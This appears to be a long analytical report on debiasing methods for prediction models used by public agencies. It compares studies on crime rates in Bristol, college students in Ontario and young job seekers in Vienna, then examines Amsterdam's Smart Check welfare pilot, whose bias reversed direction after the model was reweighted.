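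The effect of adding data on younger people also depended on the model. It made little difference to cardiovascular predictions for older people with boosted decision trees, but made them worse with logistic regression. In the latter case, Vethman and colleagues recommend a separate model for the older group.

They could not apply the plots to ethnicity because non-Western migrants were only 1.3% of the participants, compared with 3.2% of the region's population and nearly 15% of the country's. An agency would have the same problem, because it needs a fair number of files from a group before it can find out whether more would help.

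### When extra data makes predictions worse

The scaling law assumes that more data never raises a group's error, but Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in the same paper. One source supplied 7,401 of their 16,965 skin-lesion training images, all of benign lesions. When they left that source out of training, the AUC on images from the other sources rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

The follow-up study *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) described two ways that adding data from one group can worsen predictions for another. First, the model may be too simple to fit both groups. Suppose savings above €5,000 usually signal undeclared income, but only savings above €9,000 do so in the community with the savings club. If the formula allows only one cutoff for everyone, every added file from the majority pulls it towards €5,000 and makes predictions for the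 community worse. Second, both groups may follow the same pattern, but one group's records may contain more random error. Adding a small number of these noisier files can harm predictions for the other group, although adding a large number eventually helps.

In the first case, the model needs a separate cutoff for each group, which may raise legal problems because it treats people differently by group. In the second, separate models would waste useful data, so the researchers recommend giving the noisier files a different weight instead.

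The effect also appeared in real text. When a model predicted whether a book review came with five stars, adding fantasy reviews to its training data could slightly reduce its accuracy on history reviews, and vice versa. This happened mainly when the training data already included plenty of reviews from the genre being tested. Models that detect abusive comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims showed the same effect. Using larger models did not reliably solve the problem, since adding layers sometimes made it worse.

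*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested whether adding hospital records from other sources improved intensive-care predictions for different racial groups. Choosing sources that raised a group's representation did not reliably help, and neither did choosing sources that resembled the original data. The best results for most groups came from both selecting the added data carefully and recalibrating the scores. A city that pools its welfare files with a neighbouring city's could also find that the extra data does not reliably help if the two investigate different people or define an error differently.

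### Biases that researchers did not inject

Ceccon and colleagues removed people and changed labels according to simple rules, but the gaps and errors in real records are less regular. People who avoid a welfare office may differ from those who come, so its files may not be a random sample of the group. Label errors may be concentrated in one district or come from one investigator, and the same records may also leave people out.

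Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied label errors that were already in their data. Their models outlined breast tumours on scans. Each scan had an outline by an expert and another by an existing computer program, which was less accurate for younger women. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups and scored the models' outlines from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the experts' outlines.

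With expert labels, the average score was 0.730 for women up to 40 and 0.770 for the oldest group, so training on equal numbers from each age group had not closed the gap. Giving each group the same number of easy and hard cases barely changed the gap. Training on the program's outlines instead of the experts' labels widened it from 0.040 to 0.066. Scores fell for both groups, but about twice as much for the younger women. This supports the finding that biased labels cause harm even when groups are equally represented, though outlining a tumour is a very different task from predicting an error in a benefit claim.

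The choice of test labels also affected the measured gap. When Parikh and colleagues scored the expert-trained model against the program's outlines, the gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040. An agency that tests a model against its own investigators' findings may also misjudge the gap, and may have no expert labels to check against.

Public benchmark datasets do not reproduce this situation well. The Adult data, for example, include an income for everyone, and none of Ceccon and colleagues' distortions imitates selective labels. Even their unaltered test data are not entirely clean, since Compas counts arrests rather than offences.

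### When more data from a group should help

These results conflict less than they seem to. Adding training cases from a group should help when the relationship between inputs and outcome is different in that group, the model can detect the difference, and the labels are reliable. The benefit should be greatest when the training data include few or no cases from the group. Predicting cardiovascular disease across age groups meets these conditions, and so do some tasks in which people's appearance affects the images. Facial recognition is the best-known of these tasks in public services.

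*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* links the effect of balance to the separation of groups inside a model, and Ceccon and colleagues' results fit that link fairly well. Removing a whole group changed the recall gap by 5 to 13 points in the four comparisons with proxy strength above 0.9, and by no more than 2 in the others. But in two of those four, the gap shrank. Separation may therefore indicate that a group's share of the training data matters, but not whether a larger share will narrow the gap.

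Adding more cases from a group is unlikely to help much if the model's results for that group have already levelled off, or if the group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available inputs. Where officials' labels are wrong, more cases from the same process can make the problem worse. In fraud detection, collecting more cases also means investigating more people in that group, many of whom will have done nothing wrong. Better labels, or checks on a random sample of all applicants, should come first. A college that wants to predict which students will leave has a stronger case for collecting more data, because it can usually find out whether a student left.

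An agency with reliable test labels can try a cheap version of these experiments before collecting more data. It can withhold a random half of a group's training files, retrain the model several times and check how much the group's errors rise. If they barely rise, doubling the group's files will probably not reduce them much either.

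## Experiments that apply debiasing to public records

Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged datasets to see what effect each kind of damage had. Other researchers have trained models on unaltered public records, applied standard debiasing methods and measured whether the gap between groups narrowed. The methods mostly failed on crime figures from Bristol, moved errors between groups on student records from a college in Ontario, and narrowed the gap between women and men on the records of young job seekers in Vienna. All three studies used past data, so they can't show what happens when staff act on a corrected model, as staff did in Amsterdam's trial of reweighting.

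### Crime rates in Bristol

Bo and colleagues built their dataset from the city council's open data on Bristol's 34 wards, which are local voting areas. Each of the 2,481 rows gives the rate of one type of crime in one ward in one year, along with figures on jobs, school absence, free school meals, disadvantaged pupils and young offenders. The ethnic and religious make-up of each ward comes from the 2021 census.

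The researchers trained four models to predict the crime rate: a small neural network, a decision tree, and two models that combine many trees (a random forest and gradient boosting). In one test, they trained each model on data from 2016 to 2021 and predicted 2022, as a city would have to. In the other, they set aside a random fifth of all rows for testing. The average error was 3 to 5 crimes per 1,000 residents, while the highest recorded rate was 477.

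To look for unfairness, the researchers compared the average error in wards with a high share of a given group, such as Chinese residents, with the average error in wards with a low share. This measure ignores direction, so predicting 20 crimes too many counts the same as predicting 20 too few. It also depends on scale, since a 10% error is 30 crimes in a ward with 300 but 3 in a ward with 30. Wards with more minority residents had more recorded crime, so part of the gap may reflect higher recorded crime rather than a worse model.

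The researchers tried oversampling, MixUp, weights based on group size, and perturbation, which adds a little random noise to the copied rows. They tested each method on four groups (the wards' Chinese, Middle Eastern, Christian and Buddhist shares), with four models and two ways of splitting the data, for a total of 128 combinations. A method counted as effective if it cut the gap by more than 25%. The table gives some of the gaps for wards with high and low Chinese shares, in crimes per 1,000 residents.

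| Model and test | No method | Oversampling | MixUp | Perturbation | Group-size weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network, 2022 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 |
| Neural network, random rows | 13.5 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| Random forest, 2022 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.3 | 20.3 |
| Random forest, random rows | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| Gradient boosting, 2022 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 18.6 |
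| Gradient boosting, random rows | 19.0 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

MixUp cut the random forest's gap by a third when the test year was 2022 but widened it when the test rows were chosen at random. It widened the neural network's gap on the 2022 test and narrowed it on the random rows. A city that chose a method because it worked with one model, or on one kind of test, could easily have widened the gap with another.

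Across all combinations, the methods reached the 25% mark in 3 of 64 cases when predicting 2022 and in 6 of 64 on random rows. The gap grew in at least 33 cases in the first test and in 36 in the second. Many of the 128 changes were small compared with the variation between training runs and probably reflect no real effect. The paper's success counts add up to nine by method but ten by model, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

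#### Why the methods failed in Bristol

Bo and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to shifts in the city's data between 2016 and 2022. This fits the better results on random rows, where training and test data come from the same years. But even there, only 6 out of 64 attempts succeeded, so change over time cannot be the main reason.

A likelier explanation is that all four methods do much the same thing. They give the rarer kind of ward more rows or more weight, which helps only if a shortage of such rows caused the errors. Chinese residents make up less than 1% of the population in most wards but 7.6% in the Central ward. The researchers set the cutoff for a "high" share halfway between the smallest and largest shares, at roughly 4%, so the "high" set may contain Central and few other wards, if any, and copying Central's rows adds no new information.

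The researchers also removed all ethnic and religious data from the neural network's inputs and tested it on random rows. They call the differences slight, and the two largest gaps barely moved, with the Chinese gap going from 13.4 to 13.5 and the Hindu gap from 13.9 to 12.6. But the gap for white residents' share fell from 2.5 to 0.6, and the gap for Caribbean residents' share fell from 7.1 to 5.0. By the 25% standard, removing the data would have counted as effective for 5 of the 12 groups tested, a better rate than any of the four debiasing methods achieved. However, most of those five gaps were already small, and the researchers tested only one model this way, on the easier test.

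#### Combinations of race and religion

Bo and colleagues also found a gap that appeared only when they combined characteristics. The neural network's error was almost the same in wards with high and low African shares, a difference of 0.04 crimes per 1,000. But the error differed between wards with high and low Muslim shares by 0.5 where the African share was low and by 5.1 where it was high. Averaged over six religious categories, these gaps were 0.4 and 4.5.

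The paper describes this as severe unfairness to African people, a stronger claim than the data support. A ward with many African and many Muslim residents may have few residents who are both. Dividing 34 wards by two characteristics can also leave very few wards in each group, so one unusual ward could produce the whole difference. The result is a good reason to check combinations of characteristics, though it is weak evidence about any particular combination.

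The models in this study predict recorded crime, so even a model with equal errors everywhere would still be predicting the records, including any distortion in them. The models also did not make decisions about individuals, so their errors do not correspond to people wrongly flagged or missed.

### Student records in Ontario

McConvey and colleagues did have outcomes for individuals. Their data covered 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, and their model used information available at enrolment to predict whether each student would finish their programme in the allowed time. The college buys its prediction software and cannot change the model inside, so the researchers trained a substitute of the same general type and tried six ways of adjusting its predictions without changing the model itself. They tested the results on 42,138 students whose records had not been used to train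 the model or set up the adjustments.

Here, a student is "missed" if the model predicted success but the student did not finish in time (the paper's "false positive"). The missed rate is the share of students the model did not flag among all who did not finish in time. A student who was flagged but finished in time is "needlessly flagged", and the needlessly flagged rate is the share of such students among all who finished in time.

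Before any adjustment, the model missed 44% of struggling domestic students and 56% of struggling international students. It needlessly flagged 8% of successful domestic students and 2% of successful international ones. International students were therefore better off if a flag carries a stigma, but worse off if it brings a chance of help. The table shows these rates after four of the adjustments, one of which has two versions.

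| Adjustment | Group | Missed before | Missed after | Needlessly flagged before | Needlessly flagged after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bias scores | Women | 56.1% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Bias scores | Men | 40.6% | 73.4% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Surrogate model | Domestic | 43.8% | 43.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Surrogate model | International | 56.3% | 77.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Reject option | Domestic | 43.8% | 38.4% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
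| Reject option | International | 56.3% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Reject option, redirected | Domestic | 43.8% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Reject option, redirected | International | 56.3% | 46.2% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Equal flag rates | Domestic | 43.8% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 37.1% |
| Equal flag rates | International | 56.3% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 50.0% |

#### Fairness theatre

The first adjustment gives each prediction a "bias score" and reverses those that score above a limit. For gender, the researchers' version aimed to recognise successful women and successful men equally often. It cut the difference in needless flags from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but did so by removing most of the flags. The published rates imply that it spared about 1,500 successful students a needless flag and caused the model to miss about 3,400 more students who were struggling.

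McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on an institution's dashboard converge but the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse. The term does not imply intent to deceive. They do not apply it to adjustments that change almost nothing, such as recalibrating each group separately. That altered at most 23 of the 42,138 predictions, so it improved neither the dashboard nor anyone's situation.

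When the researchers applied the same bias-score method to residency, under the strict limit that had worked for gender, it gave every student the same prediction. They had to relax the limit, and the method then changed only 76 predictions.

#### Help for the wrong group

Two of the adjustments treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. When used to correct for residency, they favoured international students, whom the model already predicted would succeed more often than domestic students.

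One of these adjustments trains a second, "surrogate" model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all towards success, which cut their flag rate from 8.4% to 4.4%. The rates imply that roughly 580 of the 706 were struggling students who lost their flag. The adjustment therefore widened the gap in flag rates and harmed the international students who needed help.

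The reject option, which changes only uncertain predictions, made the same mistake. McConvey and colleagues ran both methods again, this time favouring the group with the lower rate of predicted success. The surrogate method changed nothing, because other parts of their adaptation were also built on the assumption that the disadvantaged group was a minority. The reject option cut the gap in flag rates from about 16 points to 9, in missed students from 12.5 points to 3.7, and in needless flags from 6 points to 1.

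That is an improvement on all three measures of equality, and the paper understates it. But by the published rates, the model missed about 510 more struggling domestic students and 280 fewer international ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the college weighs the two groups, which the software cannot determine. The researchers add that a low rate of predicted success doesn't prove disadvantage, and that students and staff should help decide which group needs the correction.

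#### Capacity and small groups

The adjustment that equalizes flag rates missed far fewer students, but only because it flagged about half of all students. In the researchers' example, a college has 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, so each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. That workload results mostly from the 50% target the researchers chose, not from equalizing flag rates. A target closer to the model's original flag rate of roughly 18% would have fitted the college's capacity much better.

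None of the adjustments clearly helped students in the "Unknown Gender" category. The test data included 42 such students, 18 of whom finished in time. The model needlessly flagged 6 of those 18 (33%), but with so few students the margin of error runs from 12% to 57%.

The researchers also had to drop a seventh method. Its published form handles only two groups at a time, and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing and more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

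McConvey and colleagues can't say whether their substitute predicts like the college's real system. They adapted several of the published methods, so the smallest-group rule is a fault in their versions and not necessarily in the originals. An agency could buy a fairness tool with the same fault and not know it. The outcome measure is also crude, because a student who transferred to another college counts as unsuccessful, and some students may have finished only because an earlier warning system brought them help.

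### Young job seekers in Vienna

An earlier study, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. It examined AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service began piloting in 2018 to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. People with a chance above 66% were to get less support, on the assumption that they would manage without it. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, and the employment service challenged the ban in court.

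The researchers rebuilt the version for young adults from coefficients that the service had published. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They also trained a new logistic regression model on 70% of these people and kept the other 30%, about 203 people, as the test group. A prediction of re-employment was correct if the person worked at least 90 days within seven months.

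Critics had objected that the main AMAS model lowered women's scores. The young adults' version raises them slightly, but lowers them again for women with care obligations, while ignoring men's care obligations. In the Vienna data, it classified a much larger share of women than men as likely to find work (the reported figures imply about 21% and under 2%). Women who would not find work were therefore much more likely than men in the same position to miss out on support.

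The table again uses "missed", here for people who did not find work although the model predicted they would. Each gap is the women's rate minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed | Gap in predicted re-employment | Gap in missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AMAS | 67% | 7% | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, separate thresholds | 64% | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| New model | 69% | 13% | 30 | 23 |
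| New model, reweighting | 66% | 11% | 10 | 9 |
| New model, recoded inputs | 64% | 19% | 9 | 6 |
| New model, fairness constraint | 66% | 13% | 12 | 0 |
| New model, separate thresholds | 65% | 17% | 3 | 3 |

The "recoded inputs" method transforms the data to hide gender while keeping other information. All the methods in the table reduced both gaps by more than half. The researchers also tried the reject option, which had no effect because too few people scored near the threshold.

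The paper's abstract says that most methods improved fairness "without compromising performance", but the body describes a modest drop, with accuracy falling by 3 to 5 percentage points. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only about a third of these young people found work, so predicting that nobody would find work would be right about two-thirds of the time. AMAS did no better than that, which means there was little performance to lose.

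Both methods also worsened performance on other measures. The fairness constraint reduced the new model's AUC from 0.64 to 0.56, not far above guessing. Separate thresholds for AMAS raised the overall missed rate from 7% to 11%. The rates imply that women's risk of being missed fell from about 19% to 13%, while men's rose from almost nothing to about 10%, so part of the new equality came from making men worse off.

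Reweighting was arguably the most successful method. It cut the new model's gap between women's and men's missed rates from 23 percentage points to 9 and lowered the overall missed rate from 13% to 11%. The rates imply that women's risk of being missed fell from about 28% to 17%, while men's rose from about 5% to 8%. The employment service would also have supported 78% of the people who found work anyway, up from 69%. An agency that cares more about missing people than about spending on those who need no help might accept that increase.

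AMAS predicted re-employment for only about 20 of the 203 people in the test group. The group included about 80 women, so one changed prediction moves the women's rate by more than a percentage point. The study gives no margins of error for the gaps, and Achterhold and colleagues call it an open question whether debiasing can reliably reduce them.

### Why the results differ

Bristol's 25% standard does not explain the contrast with Vienna. The Vienna methods would have met it easily, and fewer than half of the Bristol combinations would have succeeded even if any narrowing had counted.

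The Vienna methods directly adjusted either the link between gender and the prediction or the difference in error rates, while the Bristol methods mainly evened out the amount of data from each kind of ward rather than directly targeting the gap in errors. For example, the Vienna weights depended on the combination of gender and outcome, while the Bristol weights depended only on group size. The Vienna study also had an easier task because it compared two groups of similar size, and its test group came from the same city and the same few months as its training data.

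The Ontario and Vienna experiments differ more in how the researchers judged the results than in the results themselves. In Ontario, the bias-score method lowered accuracy from about 84% to 79%, a loss close to those in Vienna. The method would have looked successful if the researchers had reported only the smaller gap and the modest drop in accuracy. McConvey and colleagues judged it unsuccessful because they counted the people the model missed. By the same test, reweighting looks good in Vienna, but the separate thresholds look rather less good.

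Such trade-offs also appear beyond these three datasets. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight debiasing methods on 44 prediction tasks using social, financial and medical data, and found zero-sum trade-offs, in which one group's gain comes with another's loss.

### Choosing which groups to balance

An agency that finds a gap between women and men normally applies a debiasing method to those two groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that this can make the gap worse. They took the idea from a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Other researchers later found that the model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images.

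The same thing could happen in the invented city. Suppose caseworkers used to give paper forms to applicants they doubted, while everyone else applied online. Most paper applications in the files then contain errors and most online ones do not, so the model learns to flag paper. If this pattern holds in 95% of women's files and 80% of men's, it will hold in 80% to 95% of the weighted files however the city weights women against men, and the model will still learn it. If the city instead gives equal total weight to each of the four combinations of form (paper or online) and finding (error or no error), the pattern holds in half the weighted files and the form no longer predicts errors.

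Alloula and colleagues built the same proportions, 95% and 80%, into four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of celebrities and online comments. The misleading pattern appeared only in the training data. They then applied four debiasing methods using many different groupings. The table gives the average results for the two reweighting methods, with the groupings translated into the city's terms.

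| Groups used for debiasing | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between sexes, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Form and finding | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Form, finding and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by the equivalent of sex gave worse overall results than no debiasing in 10 of 16 tests. Random groups usually made results worse too. With the right grouping, the reweighting methods lost little performance when up to 10% of cases were in the wrong group, and they still beat the model without debiasing when the error rate was higher.

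Alloula and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely reweighting can make the training data resemble the test data. Balancing by sex did not make the two more similar. Balancing by form and finding removed most of the difference, and adding sex removed the rest. Across the four datasets, groupings that made the training data more similar to the test data also tended to produce more accurate models.

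The researchers did not use public records, and they knew what was misleading the model because they had introduced it themselves. An agency rarely knows this, and it may not have recorded the relevant characteristic. They advise looking for the cause of a gap before correcting it, and leaving the model alone if nobody has any idea what the cause is. It is reasonable not to apply the debiasing method in that case, but less reasonable to keep using the model, since an agency can also stop using a model whose errors it can't explain. Whatever groups the agency uses for the correction, it should still measure the results for the groups it wants to protect.

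The Bristol experiment may have balanced on the wrong characteristic. Among the ethnic groups studied, the gap was most obvious between wards with high and low Chinese shares, and Central has by far the highest Chinese share. If people from the rest of the city go to Central to shop and drink, much of its crime will involve visitors, so its crime rate per resident will be high and hard to predict from data on jobs and schools. The residents' ethnicity would then have little to do with the error. Adding a count of visitors or late-night venues might narrow the gap more than any of the four methods did.

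## A field trial: Amsterdam's screening of welfare applications

In 2023 Amsterdam used a reweighted version of its Smart Check model on incoming welfare applications. The model had passed the city's fairness test on earlier applications. In live use it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners, the opposite of the first version's bias.

### Aims and design

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers sent doubtful applications to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of the cases. These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun that draws on interviews with the officials involved. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations,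 and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid have to repay the money.

Fairness was a pressing concern because an algorithm had recently helped Dutch tax officials wrongly accuse tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of these parents were migrants or migrants' children.

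The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, income, housing situation, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up to get the score. An employee can therefore see, for example, that an applicant's assets raised the score a lot and the number of addresses raised it a little, but can't see whether the labels the model learned from were right.

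The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. This difference makes it hard to interpret a score at the city's threshold of 0.56. If exactly half the training cases were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case from a similar mix was worth investigating. If only 7% of live applications were worth investigating, and doubtful and sound applications otherwise looked as they did in the training data, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. The threshold would have to be about 0.94 to represent a 56% chance among live applications.

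### Why the city chose equal false positive share

Amsterdam decided that the model should wrongly flag an equal share of each group. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials had considered how an unfounded investigation harms people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected equal false discovery rates because they thought this measure put too much weight on the efficiency of the model's flags and too little on the model's overall effect on vulnerable groups.

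*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for its developers, reaches the same criterion through a series of questions. The questions lead to false positive share when developers care about unequal errors, trust their labels, plan a punitive intervention and are concerned about everyone in a group. The handbook adds that this measure may be useful when developers lack information on missed cases.

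By the handbook's logic, however, Smart Check should perhaps not have got that far. Developers who don't trust their labels are supposed to take a different approach, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were subjective.

Equal false positive shares can also conceal unequal risks for blameless people when base rates differ, as the first model's results show.

### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

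Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows of the table follow from them.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Implied base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Implied recall | 59.2% | 44.4% |

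Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of the group that should not be flagged. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, which leaves a base rate of 59.7%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53.0%, which leaves 47.0%. Recall is the flag rate minus the false positive share, all divided by the base rate.

These numbers satisfy Chouldechova's identity, which links the false positive rate to the base rate, the false discovery rate and recall:

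- For non-Dutch applicants, (0.597 / 0.403) × (0.333 / 0.667) × 0.592 is about 44%.
- For Dutch applicants, (0.470 / 0.530) × (0.396 / 0.604) × 0.444 is about 26%.

Any consistent set of counts would pass this check, so it can't establish whether the labels were right, but it does show where the gap comes from. A blameless non-Dutch applicant was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one. The difference in base rates alone would multiply the risk by about 1.67. Higher recall for non-Dutch applicants would multiply it by another 1.33, and their lower false discovery rate would reduce it by about a quarter. How unfair the model was therefore depends heavily on whether a larger share of non-Dutch applicants' applications really were worth investigating.

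Which group the model disadvantaged also depends on the measure. By false discovery rate, it did worse for Dutch applicants, since 40% of their flags were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. Equal false positive shares would not have given blameless applicants in both groups the same risk of being flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, with the same base rates, 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of blameless Dutch applicants.

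The city ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias from the model and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

This contrast looks a lot like the "bias reversal" that Rambachan and Roth described for police searches. If caseworkers needed less reason to investigate women and Dutch nationals, a model trained on their files would rate men and foreigners as riskier. The lower implied base rate for Dutch applicants fits this explanation, but a real difference between the groups would also explain it.

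### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project if it could not remove the bias. The team chose to reweight the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the cases labelled not worth investigating, it did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders' formula produces this pattern when people with a non-Western nationality are labelled worth investigating at a higher rate.

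The correction worked on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests also indicated that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. The Municipality of Amsterdam said in the national register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

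The city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the first model was already more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this difference. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

Nationality was not an input, so the new weights could change scores only through proxies for it. This may be how a correction for one group harmed another. Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular districts.

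### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April as the start and July or August as the end. The model now screened all incoming applications, and a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model also flagged more people than the old process had, although one of its main purposes was to reduce investigations. Applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers, so more people were wrongly flagged overall.

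The City of Amsterdam's overview of the project is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because they use different measures. One of the pilot's goals was to lower the proportion of false positives, which could fall slightly while the number of wrongly flagged people rose. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because it defines its measures and explains how it obtained its results. But it depended on the city, which ran the journalists' tests on confidential data and returned only totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the overall findings were the same.

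The journalists' accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, at least at first. In the Lighthouse Reports account, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Without that comparison, any difference between the pilot and earlier years could come from differences in the applicants as well as from the model.

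### Why the bias may have changed direction

The reversal is the trial's hardest result to interpret. Lighthouse Reports compares the reweighted model on the pilot applications with the original model on earlier applications, so both the weights and the applicants changed. Separating their effects would require testing both models on the pilot applications.

#### Different applicants

The last of the earlier applications dated from March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, as dated by Lighthouse Reports. In that time, the mix of applicants may have changed, or their assets and addresses may have come to indicate different things about them. In its handbook, the city warned developers that the people assessed in live use may not resemble those in the development sample.

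The test applications may also have been unusual. The published percentages suggest that about half were worth investigating, yet caseworkers flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. Either the test data contained far more doubtful applications than usual, or the experts who labelled them applied a much lower standard for "worth investigating" than investigators did for wrongdoing. Either way, a good result on these applications was weak evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary ones.

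#### A threshold that was too low

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the pilot's threshold was too low, as one would expect after training on so many doubtful cases. A low threshold explains the large number of flags well, and the city could have fixed it easily. It explains less well why the bias changed direction. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags in every group and could have changed the gap between groups, but there is no particular reason why a low threshold should harm women and Dutch nationals more.

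#### Subjective labels

A flag counts as wrong if an employee later judges it unnecessary. The experts who reviewed the earlier applications knew their findings had no consequences, while those in the pilot were handling live cases. If the two groups applied different standards, the measured bias could change even if the model treated everyone the same way.

Both the pilot and the caseworkers produced more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. If city staff tend to clear people in these groups more readily once an investigation begins, flags on them will look wrong more often, whether a caseworker or the model selected them. The city could have checked this by having two employees independently review a sample of flagged applications without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

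#### Chance

The first model's percentages give a rough idea of how many people were involved. The smallest group that could produce all four non-Dutch figures is 345 applicants, of whom 183 were flagged, 61 of them wrongly. For Dutch applicants, a group of 876 with 303 flagged, 120 of them wrongly, matches three of the figures exactly and differs from the fourth by 0.01 percentage points. Larger groups could also fit.

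If these were the real counts, the gap in false positive share was 4.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6. The original bias against non-Dutch applicants, as measured by the city's chosen criterion, could therefore have been due to chance. The gap in flag rates was 18 points, with a margin of about 6, which is too large to be due to chance. The difference between Western and non-Western nationalities was larger and so perhaps more reliable, depending on the size of those groups.

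Chance could also have affected the pilot. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher risk would mean wrong flags for 18.3% of the women, a difference of 3.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.6. The same ratio would be more convincing if the model had wrongly flagged a larger share of both groups. Lighthouse Reports describes the pilot's gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that gap.

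Reusing the same test data makes this problem worse. The team saw a gap on the earlier applications, changed the weights and judged the new model on those same applications. If some of the original gap was due to chance, the change corrected for a difference that would not have appeared among new applicants, and may have created one in the opposite direction.

The threshold probably caused most of the excess flags, but the change in the direction of the bias may have come from a combination of chance, different applicants and inconsistent labels. The trial shows that a model can pass a fairness test on past applications and fail the same test a year later. It doesn't prove that reweighting caused the failure, since the unweighted model might have done worse, or that reweighting would fail in another city.

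### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports describes fairness as a game of "whack a mole", in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. This happened in Amsterdam, where, on the earlier applications, reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates.

Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often. To even out the false positive shares, the model had to flag more Dutch applicants, presumably including less certain cases, which tends to raise their false discovery rate. It also had to drop some of the less certain flags among non-Dutch applicants, which tends to lower theirs.

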